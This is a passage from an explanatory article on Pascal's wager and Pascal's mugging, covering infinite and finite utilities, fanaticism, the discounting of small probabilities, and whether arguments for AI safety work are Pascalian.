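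Another of Hájek's proposals gives each outcome a heavenly score and an earthly score, and compares the earthly scores only if the heavenly ones are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Salvation has a heavenly score of 1 and the coin toss halves the chance of it, so wagering outright scores higher. But a third kind of value might outrank the heavenly kind. Hájek also considers whether people might have a limited capacity for happiness, which salvation would fill. He then asks why God would not have given them a higher limit.

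The dilemma is a serious problem for Pascal's theology, but it gives a person who is deciding how to live no reason to toss the coin. Even if something better than salvation is conceivable, it makes no difference to the decision if it isn't available. The theology is also open to doubt. *Surreal Decisions* questions whether it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple, and Herzberg suggests that a saved person could be even happier if the people they love were saved too.

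### New numbers

Even so, replacing ∞ with ω does not answer McClennen, because someone still has to prove that the Expectation rule follows from reasonable axioms when utilities can be infinite. Herzberg does this with hyperreal numbers, another system that contains infinite numbers and also infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. He proves a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which the chances in a gamble can be infinitesimal. This deals with the dollar. If salvation has an infinite utility *H*, a chance of 1/*H* is worth

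1/*H* × *H* = 1

which is the gamble that was missing before. Herzberg's version of the Continuity axiom is weaker than the usual one, and requires only that some such gambles are worse than the dollar and others better.

The method assumes that a person has definite preferences among gambles with infinitesimal chances, which is a lot to ask. Jordan had already objected to an earlier hyperreal proposal because nobody knows how to measure such a probability. He added that people should distrust any version of the wager that their grocer could not use. This second objection seems unfair, because a grocer can see that a better chance of the same prize is preferable without knowing about hyperreals, just as shoppers can add prices without knowing the axioms of arithmetic.

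Herzberg also responds to Hájek's dilemma. Hájek saw no prospect of a value that cannot grow by addition but shrinks when multiplied by a probability below one. Herzberg constructs a set of numbers whose largest member has both properties, so the combination is mathematically possible. But his theorem for these numbers covers only someone who is indifferent among all final outcomes other than salvation, and few of the people Pascal was addressing are likely to have been that indifferent to how their earthly lives went.

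In 2011 Herzberg thought it was unclear how to prove a similar theorem for surreal numbers. Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio have since proved one in *Surreal Decisions*. Their theory ranks the coin tosses correctly. If heads gives ω and tails gives 10,000 units, the game is worth 0.5ω + 5,000. If tails loses 10,000 instead, it is worth 0.5ω − 5,000. Since ω − ω is zero, a fair toss between infinite bliss and infinite misery is worth zero, and a toss that favours bliss by nine to one is worth 0.8ω.

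They also have a good reply to Hájek. Utilities only represent a person's preferences, so a number larger than ω can exist without anything being better than salvation, just as using a longer tape measure does not make a table longer. One could even give an apple the value ω, as long as salvation got something infinitely larger, such as ω².

Chen and Rubio use the example of Theresa to argue that a large finite value for salvation can't replace an infinite one. She gives the god Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4. Both offer the same salvation, and no amount of money would persuade her to switch to Ra. If salvation had a finite value and each dollar were worth the same to her, a large enough bribe would have to work. Chen and Rubio admit that a bribe could also work in their own theory if her two probabilities differed only infinitesimally.

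Their proofs cover only decisions with finitely many possible states, so they don't apply to a table with a god for every real number. A more important problem is that both surreal and hyperreal numbers give the sceptic a new way to resist the infinite wager, which now works only for positive probabilities that are not infinitesimal. Someone who gives God a probability of 1/ω has not ruled God out, but for that person an ω-sized salvation has an expected value of one unit, which an ordinary pleasure might outweigh. Hájek credits Pascal with seeing this, because Pascal limits his claim to cases where there is "not an infinity of chances of loss".

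### Comparing without new numbers

Bartha measures how good one outcome is relative to another, with a third outcome as a base, instead of giving salvation a number of its own. With an early death as the base, salvation is infinitely good relative to a comfortable life if you would give up the comfortable life for a gamble between salvation and an early death, however small the chance of salvation. This definition refers only to preferences among gambles and does not mention infinity.

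Bartha measures every outcome relative to the best one, so salvation counts as 1 and every earthly outcome as 0. If the probability that God exists is 1%, wagering outright scores 0.01, tossing the coin 0.005 and wagering against God 0. Bartha proves that choosing the highest score follows from all the standard axioms except continuity, so he can keep monotonicity. This supplies the theory that Schlesinger's rule lacked, and Bartha says that Schlesinger's response was essentially correct. He also thinks his approach avoids Hájek's dilemma, since salvation is the best outcome but has no value of its own that could be added to.

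One drawback is that all earthly outcomes count the same when compared with salvation. If two acts give the same chance of salvation but one would also make you rich, they get the same score, and Bartha needs a further step to rank them. The choice of base can matter too. Bartha imagines two gods, Argle, who offers an endless life of finite happiness, and Bargle, who offers an endless life in which every moment is infinitely happy. He thinks a mortal would be unwise to give up a guaranteed place in Argle's heaven for a tiny chance of Bargle's, since the likely result is an ordinary death. But an angel who is already immortal has less to lose and might reasonably take the gamble.

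The main drawback of Bartha's version of the wager is that it achieves less than Pascal wanted. It begins with a person who would give up any earthly good for any chance of salvation, and it shows that this person's preferences are consistent. Bartha accepts that it does not apply to anyone else. Someone who would keep a comfortable life rather than swap it for a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven does not value heaven infinitely, in Bartha's sense, and his mathematics does not show that they should.

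Jackson and Rogers, who are less interested in axioms, separate how happy a person is in each period from how long the happiness lasts. They assume that a finite being can enjoy only a finite amount at any moment, then compare two eternal rewards by the ratio of their running totals. If one heaven gives ten units of happiness a year and another gives two, both totals grow without limit, but the first is always five times the second. They offer this as an example of how to rescue the wager and don't insist on the details.

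They concede that the method needs a limit on happiness at any one moment. Without it, a religion could promise so much happiness per second that believing in it would have the highest expected value even for someone who thought it extremely unlikely to be true. This is awkward for defenders of Pascal, because his argument depends on a reward large enough to outweigh its improbability.

### Jordan's finite wager

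By 1998 Jordan had decided that infinite utility was more trouble than it was worth. The finite wager he recommends keeps the standard axioms, under which tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth less than wagering outright. It also suits believers who think of eternity as timeless, whereas infinite utility, as Jordan understands it, comes from an endless series of happy moments and so requires time to pass in heaven. He compares the finite wager to the argument for acting on global warming without conclusive evidence because the possible harm is so great. He says the probabilities are open to dispute, but the form of the reasoning is unobjectionable.

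The finite wager has a smaller audience than the infinite one. Jordan thinks it still reaches agnostics, including those who cannot assign any probability to God's existence. Among atheists, he expects it to persuade the third who find God's existence least improbable and some of the middle third. It will "no doubt" fail to persuade the remaining third, who put the probability far below one half.

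Hájek reasonably says he can't see where these thirds come from, since Jordan never says how much salvation is worth. Suppose that a religious life is 100 units worse than a secular one if there is no God, and leave rival gods aside. If salvation is worth a million units, wagering has the higher expected value for anyone who gives God a probability above about one in 10,000. If it is worth a billion, one in ten million is enough. In his own finite version of the wager, Hájek considers the most sceptical person who will ever live, excluding those whose probability for God is zero or infinitesimal, and makes salvation valuable enough that even that person should wager. The wager fails for Jordan's lowest third only if there is some limit to what salvation could be worth, and Jordan does not give one.

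## Tiny chances of vast finite value

If a finite prize can be worth any amount, anyone who wants your money can copy Jordan's finite wager by promising a reward large enough to make up for how little you believe them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*.

Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will come back tomorrow with ten times the money. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that he would. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, but Pascal sensibly replies that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension and offers happy days of life instead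 of cash. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion:

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion = 100

Pascal would be giving up one day for an expected 100. He says he has been having doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the offer involves none, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

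Because the prize is finite, McClennen's objection to infinite utility no longer blocks the argument. Half the chance of the prize is worth half as much, as the Monotonicity axiom requires, and some chance of it is worth exactly one day. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is worth only half as much as paying outright.

A low enough limit on utility would block the mugger's argument. If no amount of happiness could be worth more than a trillion units, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of happiness could never be worth more than a ten-thousandth of a unit. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that standard axiomatizations of expected utility theory require a limit, so McClennen's appeal to the axioms still has some force here. But the axioms don't determine how high the limit is, and a limit of 1,000 quadrillion units would leave the mugger's offer as good as before.

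### A thousand good trades

Most people would keep their wallets, but the rules that would justify this have unattractive consequences in other cases. The alternative is fanaticism, the view that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, however small, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the sure good. The best-known argument for fanaticism does not depend on the mugger or on doubts about anyone's honesty.

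Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine you on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten times as many years but slightly less likely to work. Then he makes the same offer again, and again. If each trade cuts the chance by 1%, the tickets look like this:

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
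|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | about 98% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 1,375 | 10¹³⁷⁵ | less than one in a million |

Each trade seems worth making, but a person who makes all 1,375 has exchanged a certain year of life for near-certain death that night. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the devil cuts the chance of survival by 0.1% at a time, and after 50,000 trades it is below one in 10²¹. Repeated trades of this kind can lead from any certain good to an arbitrarily small chance of a much greater one.

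Beckstead and Thomas describe three ways to respond. You can accept the last ticket, which is fanaticism, or "recklessness" in their terms. You can be "timid" and say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or you can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They concentrate on the costs of the first two and leave the third to others.

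Timidity follows naturally from a limit on value. Someone might think that a life of a trillion years is already about as good as a life can be, so ten trillion would add almost nothing. Such a limit is much less plausible when the prize is other people's lives, because the billionth person you save has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since further years of suffering do not seem to matter less.

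A limit also makes the value of helping people depend, strangely, on distant events. Suppose that many wonderful things in remote galaxies long ago brought the total value of the universe close to its maximum. Greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people now in extreme poverty would then add almost no value. This is a serious problem for anyone who limits the total value of the world, though not for someone who limits only the value of their own future and is deciding whether to pay a mugger.

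### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's coins

In his paper *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and asks how you should give away $2,000. You could give it to a charity that would certainly prevent a death from malaria, or to one that researches computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, even though the research has the higher expected value, but he thinks such intuitions are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

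These mistakes are a reason for caution, but they don't show which way to correct the intuition. Wilkinson also concedes that the series of trades may not persuade everyone, since some people could find it easier to reject one of the trades than to accept fanaticism. He therefore adds other arguments, including one based on the principle that multiplying all the prizes by the same number should not change which of two gambles is better. A person who puts a limit on value could break this rule. She might prefer a 99% chance of saving ten lives to saving one for certain, yet prefer the certain option when both numbers of lives are a quadrillion times larger. According to Wilkinson, anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or let absurdly small differences in probability decide which gamble is better.

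Bradley Monton objects that we only live once. A policy of maximizing expected value does well over a very long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds this small. Wilkinson allows that this may matter when your own life is at stake, but in moral decisions he considers everyone's choices together, and over enough choices even fanatical gambles produce a net gain. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, though, eight billion people would each have to pay the mugger more than a million times before they could expect a single payout.

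Kosonen makes the point with a worse bargain. Satan tosses a coin every fifty years and will create an immense number of happy planets if it ever lands heads, but each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If everyone maximizes expected utility with no upper limit on utility, people on every planet Satan visits will accept, and the universe is almost certain to contain nothing but misery. The fanatic therefore can't defend accepting by saying that such gambles pay off in the long run.

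*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) finds a contradiction in Separability, the principle behind the argument from distant galaxies. Separability holds that if one option is better than another, it remains better when you add the same distant events to both. Russell tests it with a game, W, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. W creates two happy lives if heads comes on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. Two other games, X and Y, have the same odds but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. By Separability, playing W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

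But Russell can link the games so that the two pairs always produce the same number of lives. An extra coin decides which of X and Y creates a single life, and the other creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If W creates four lives, X and Y create one and seven, for a total of eight, the same as two copies of W. The extra coin doesn't change the odds for X or Y. So Separability implies that one pair is better than another that has exactly the same result in every case.

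This is a strong objection to Separability in its general form. But the game has infinitely many possible results, so a defender could limit the principle to gambles with finitely many. Russell shows that such restricted principles, combined with some stronger assumptions, can again support fanaticism. He finds neither of the two arguments he examines persuasive, doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and says that every consistent view is very strange. Wilkinson has since replied in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that a version of the argument using ancient Egypt in place of distant galaxies remains compelling.

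### Ignoring small chances

A simpler way to resist the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, an early probability theorist, suggested this in a 1714 letter. According to Kosonen, Monton argues that we ought to do this, and Nicholas Smith argues that we are permitted to.

The rule of ignoring unlikely outcomes needs care, because any event becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a one-in-two chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, so the rule might ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties.

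Kosonen objects that people who ignore small probabilities will pay for almost no gain. Suppose you ignore every chance below one in a million, and you hold a voucher with a 99.99% chance of becoming a lottery ticket. The ticket has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of winning an enormous prize. The voucher's overall chance of winning is slightly below your cut-off, so you treat it as worthless. The ticket's chance is at the cut-off, so you will pay a fee to swap the voucher for the ticket, even though you were 99.99% certain to get it free. A dealer could raise the 99.99% as close to 100% as he likes and still collect the fee.

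This case depends on the sudden jump at the cut-off, and Kosonen mentions that giving less weight to probabilities just above the cut-off would partly fix this. She puts more weight on a related case that supports the Independence axiom: if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same chance of some third gamble. People who ignore small chances violate this axiom, which lets a dealer exploit them. She finds no plausible way for them to avoid this, and *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) also concludes that they are exploitable. Her argument shows that ignoring small chances has a drawback, but losing a fee to a dealer is less serious than what can happen to a fanatic, who can lose everything to a stranger who promises enough.

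### Which of the older replies still work

The closest relative of the many-gods objection is the reply of Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, who present it as an analogue. They continue Bostrom's dialogue, and their Pascal first tries to make his belief fall as the promise grows. He sets the probability that the mugger can deliver *x* days of bliss at

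1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

A promise of any size is then worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers by inventing a boss whose assistants multiply so fast that the total expected reward becomes infinite again. Pascal could choose a probability that falls even faster, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

A stranger then points out that another mugger might reward Pascal for refusing. If that is as likely as the first mugger keeping his promise, the two possibilities cancel and Pascal can ignore both. Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of answer in 2007. He thought that rival gods defeat the original wager because all infinities are the same size, but that finite chances would have to cancel exactly. His point has force, because if the chance of a reward for refusing were 10% smaller than Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion, paying would still be worth an extra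 ten days, or ten times the value of the wallet. Duncan's formula for finite salvation has the same feature, though this comparison is an inference.

Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to think paying is more likely than refusing to bring the reward. Someone with unlimited magical powers would hardly need to rob people, so the mugger's request for the wallet is evidence that he has none. This reply is convincing against the mugger, but it doesn't apply to the devil's tickets, where the odds are stipulated, or to tiny chances that real evidence supports. Hiller and Hasan agree that such evidence matters. They say a driver shouldn't ignore the slight chance that a needless car journey will make the climate worse, because the journey is more likely to do harm than good.

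Jordan's reply to invented gods, that mere possibilities have no probability, resembles the rule of ignoring small chances, though this comparison is also an inference. The two rules differ because Jordan considers whether anything supports a possibility, while Bernoulli considers only how small its probability is. Jordan would dismiss the Seventh Dimension without a numerical cut-off for Kosonen's dealer to exploit, but he could not dismiss a gamble with a known chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

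Schlesinger's rule of choosing the most probable prize does not apply to the mugging, because it breaks ties between infinite expectations and the mugging involves no tie. Sorensen's doubt about gambles with a large variance does apply, though this is again an inference. The mugger's offer has an average of 100 days, but the typical spread around that average (the square root of the variance) is about ten billion days. Expected utility is therefore a poor guide to this offer if it is ever a poor guide to a gamble that happens once.

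### Is the case for AI safety a mugging?

Yudkowsky originally worried about how an AI would reason. His mugger threatens to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. An AI that considered hypotheses more probable when their descriptions were shorter would therefore not find the threat improbable enough to ignore. A person would dismiss the threat, but the AI might give it more weight than the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution.

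Derek Leben applies the wager to the decision to build AI. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), begins with the people who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 because they feared it might destroy the Earth. In the same article for Philosophy Now, he gives the name "Anti-Natalism" to the view that the overall risks of creating general AI outweigh its expected benefits, so nobody should create it. A reader on the magazine's forum remarked that he seems to equate existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential, with infinite gain or loss. If extinction is an infinite loss and building AI has any probability *p* of causing it, then building AI has an expected utility of

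(*p* × −∞) + ((1 − *p*) × a finite benefit) = −∞

However small the probability *p* of an infinite loss, no finite benefit can make up for it. But refusing to build AI also has some chance of ending in extinction, perhaps from a disease that AI would have helped to cure. Both choices then have an expected utility of minus infinity, as in Jordan's umbrella example. The same argument would also have ruled out the collider. An infinite loss is therefore a bad basis for worrying about AI, and the serious arguments use finite stakes.

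Russell quotes Bostrom's 2003 estimate that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people. On Bostrom's most conservative figures, reducing existential risk by one in a million million million million would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives. Russell says that this seems fanatical, since sacrificing those lives would almost certainly do no good. He adds that people really face this choice, because money that could prevent thousands of cases of malaria could instead go towards slightly reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, pandemics or climate change.

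In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and supports his request with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, without appealing to magic. Hiller and Hasan describe Balfour as arguing that expected utility theory would require us to base even our smallest decisions on their effects on that future. The mugger suggests that this might be a reason to abandon the theory.

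Others deny that the case for working on AI risk is Pascalian. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and argues that risks at least that probable should not be called muggings. It accepts that an argument from a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a 10⁴⁰ benefit deserves suspicion. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) says it is hard to find a principle that undermines the case for the usual projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the probability of success were one in a quadrillion.

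Much of this disagreement comes from running together three different probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and that if one is coming, the combined work of 10,000 researchers has a 1% chance of preventing it. The researchers together then have a one-in-1,000 chance of saving everyone. If each is equally likely to make the decisive contribution, the chance for any one of them is

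0.1 × 0.01 × 1/10,000 = one in ten million

The risk of catastrophe and the researchers' joint chance of preventing it are both far too large to be Pascalian, so those who deny that the argument is Pascalian have a strong case when they talk about the danger or the field as a whole. One person's chance of making the difference is only one in ten million, though that still amounts to 800 lives saved in expectation, without counting anyone born later. Whether the argument is Pascalian for an individual depends on whether that chance is too small to count.

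Kosonen considers this problem in another chapter of her thesis, where she separates the probability of a catastrophe from the probability of making a difference. If everyone ignored their own tiny chance of helping, nobody would act, and the group would lose a chance that no one thinks it should ignore. One response is to ask what people can achieve together, but she finds problems with that too. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports her view that we can discount small probabilities without giving up the priority of the far future.

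The comparison with voting is only partly helpful, because past elections provide some evidence of how often a single vote decides the result, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that one more researcher prevented. The 1% in the example could be much too high or too low. If the true figure were one in a trillion, the field's joint chance would be one in ten trillion, and the argument would have to rely on vast future populations, as Bostrom's does.

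A researcher's work could also do harm, for instance by making dangerous systems more useful and so speeding up their development. Hiller and Hasan's symmetry matters most here. If the chance of causing a catastrophe were nine in 100 million, against one in ten million of preventing one, the net benefit would fall from 800 expected lives to 80. If the two chances were equal, it would be zero. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of the risks Balfour discusses cancel in this way. But with AI, unlike with the mugger, people can look for evidence about whether a particular project is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or cause one.

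Some wagers about AI don't depend on a small probability. Stuart (2025), in *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make in the Age of AI*, uses Pascal's reasoning to argue for reforming education and labour markets. He thinks there is mounting evidence that AI could radically change work within a few years, and that preparing would cost little compared with being unprepared. His argument is more like the case for buying fire insurance than like Pascal's mugging.
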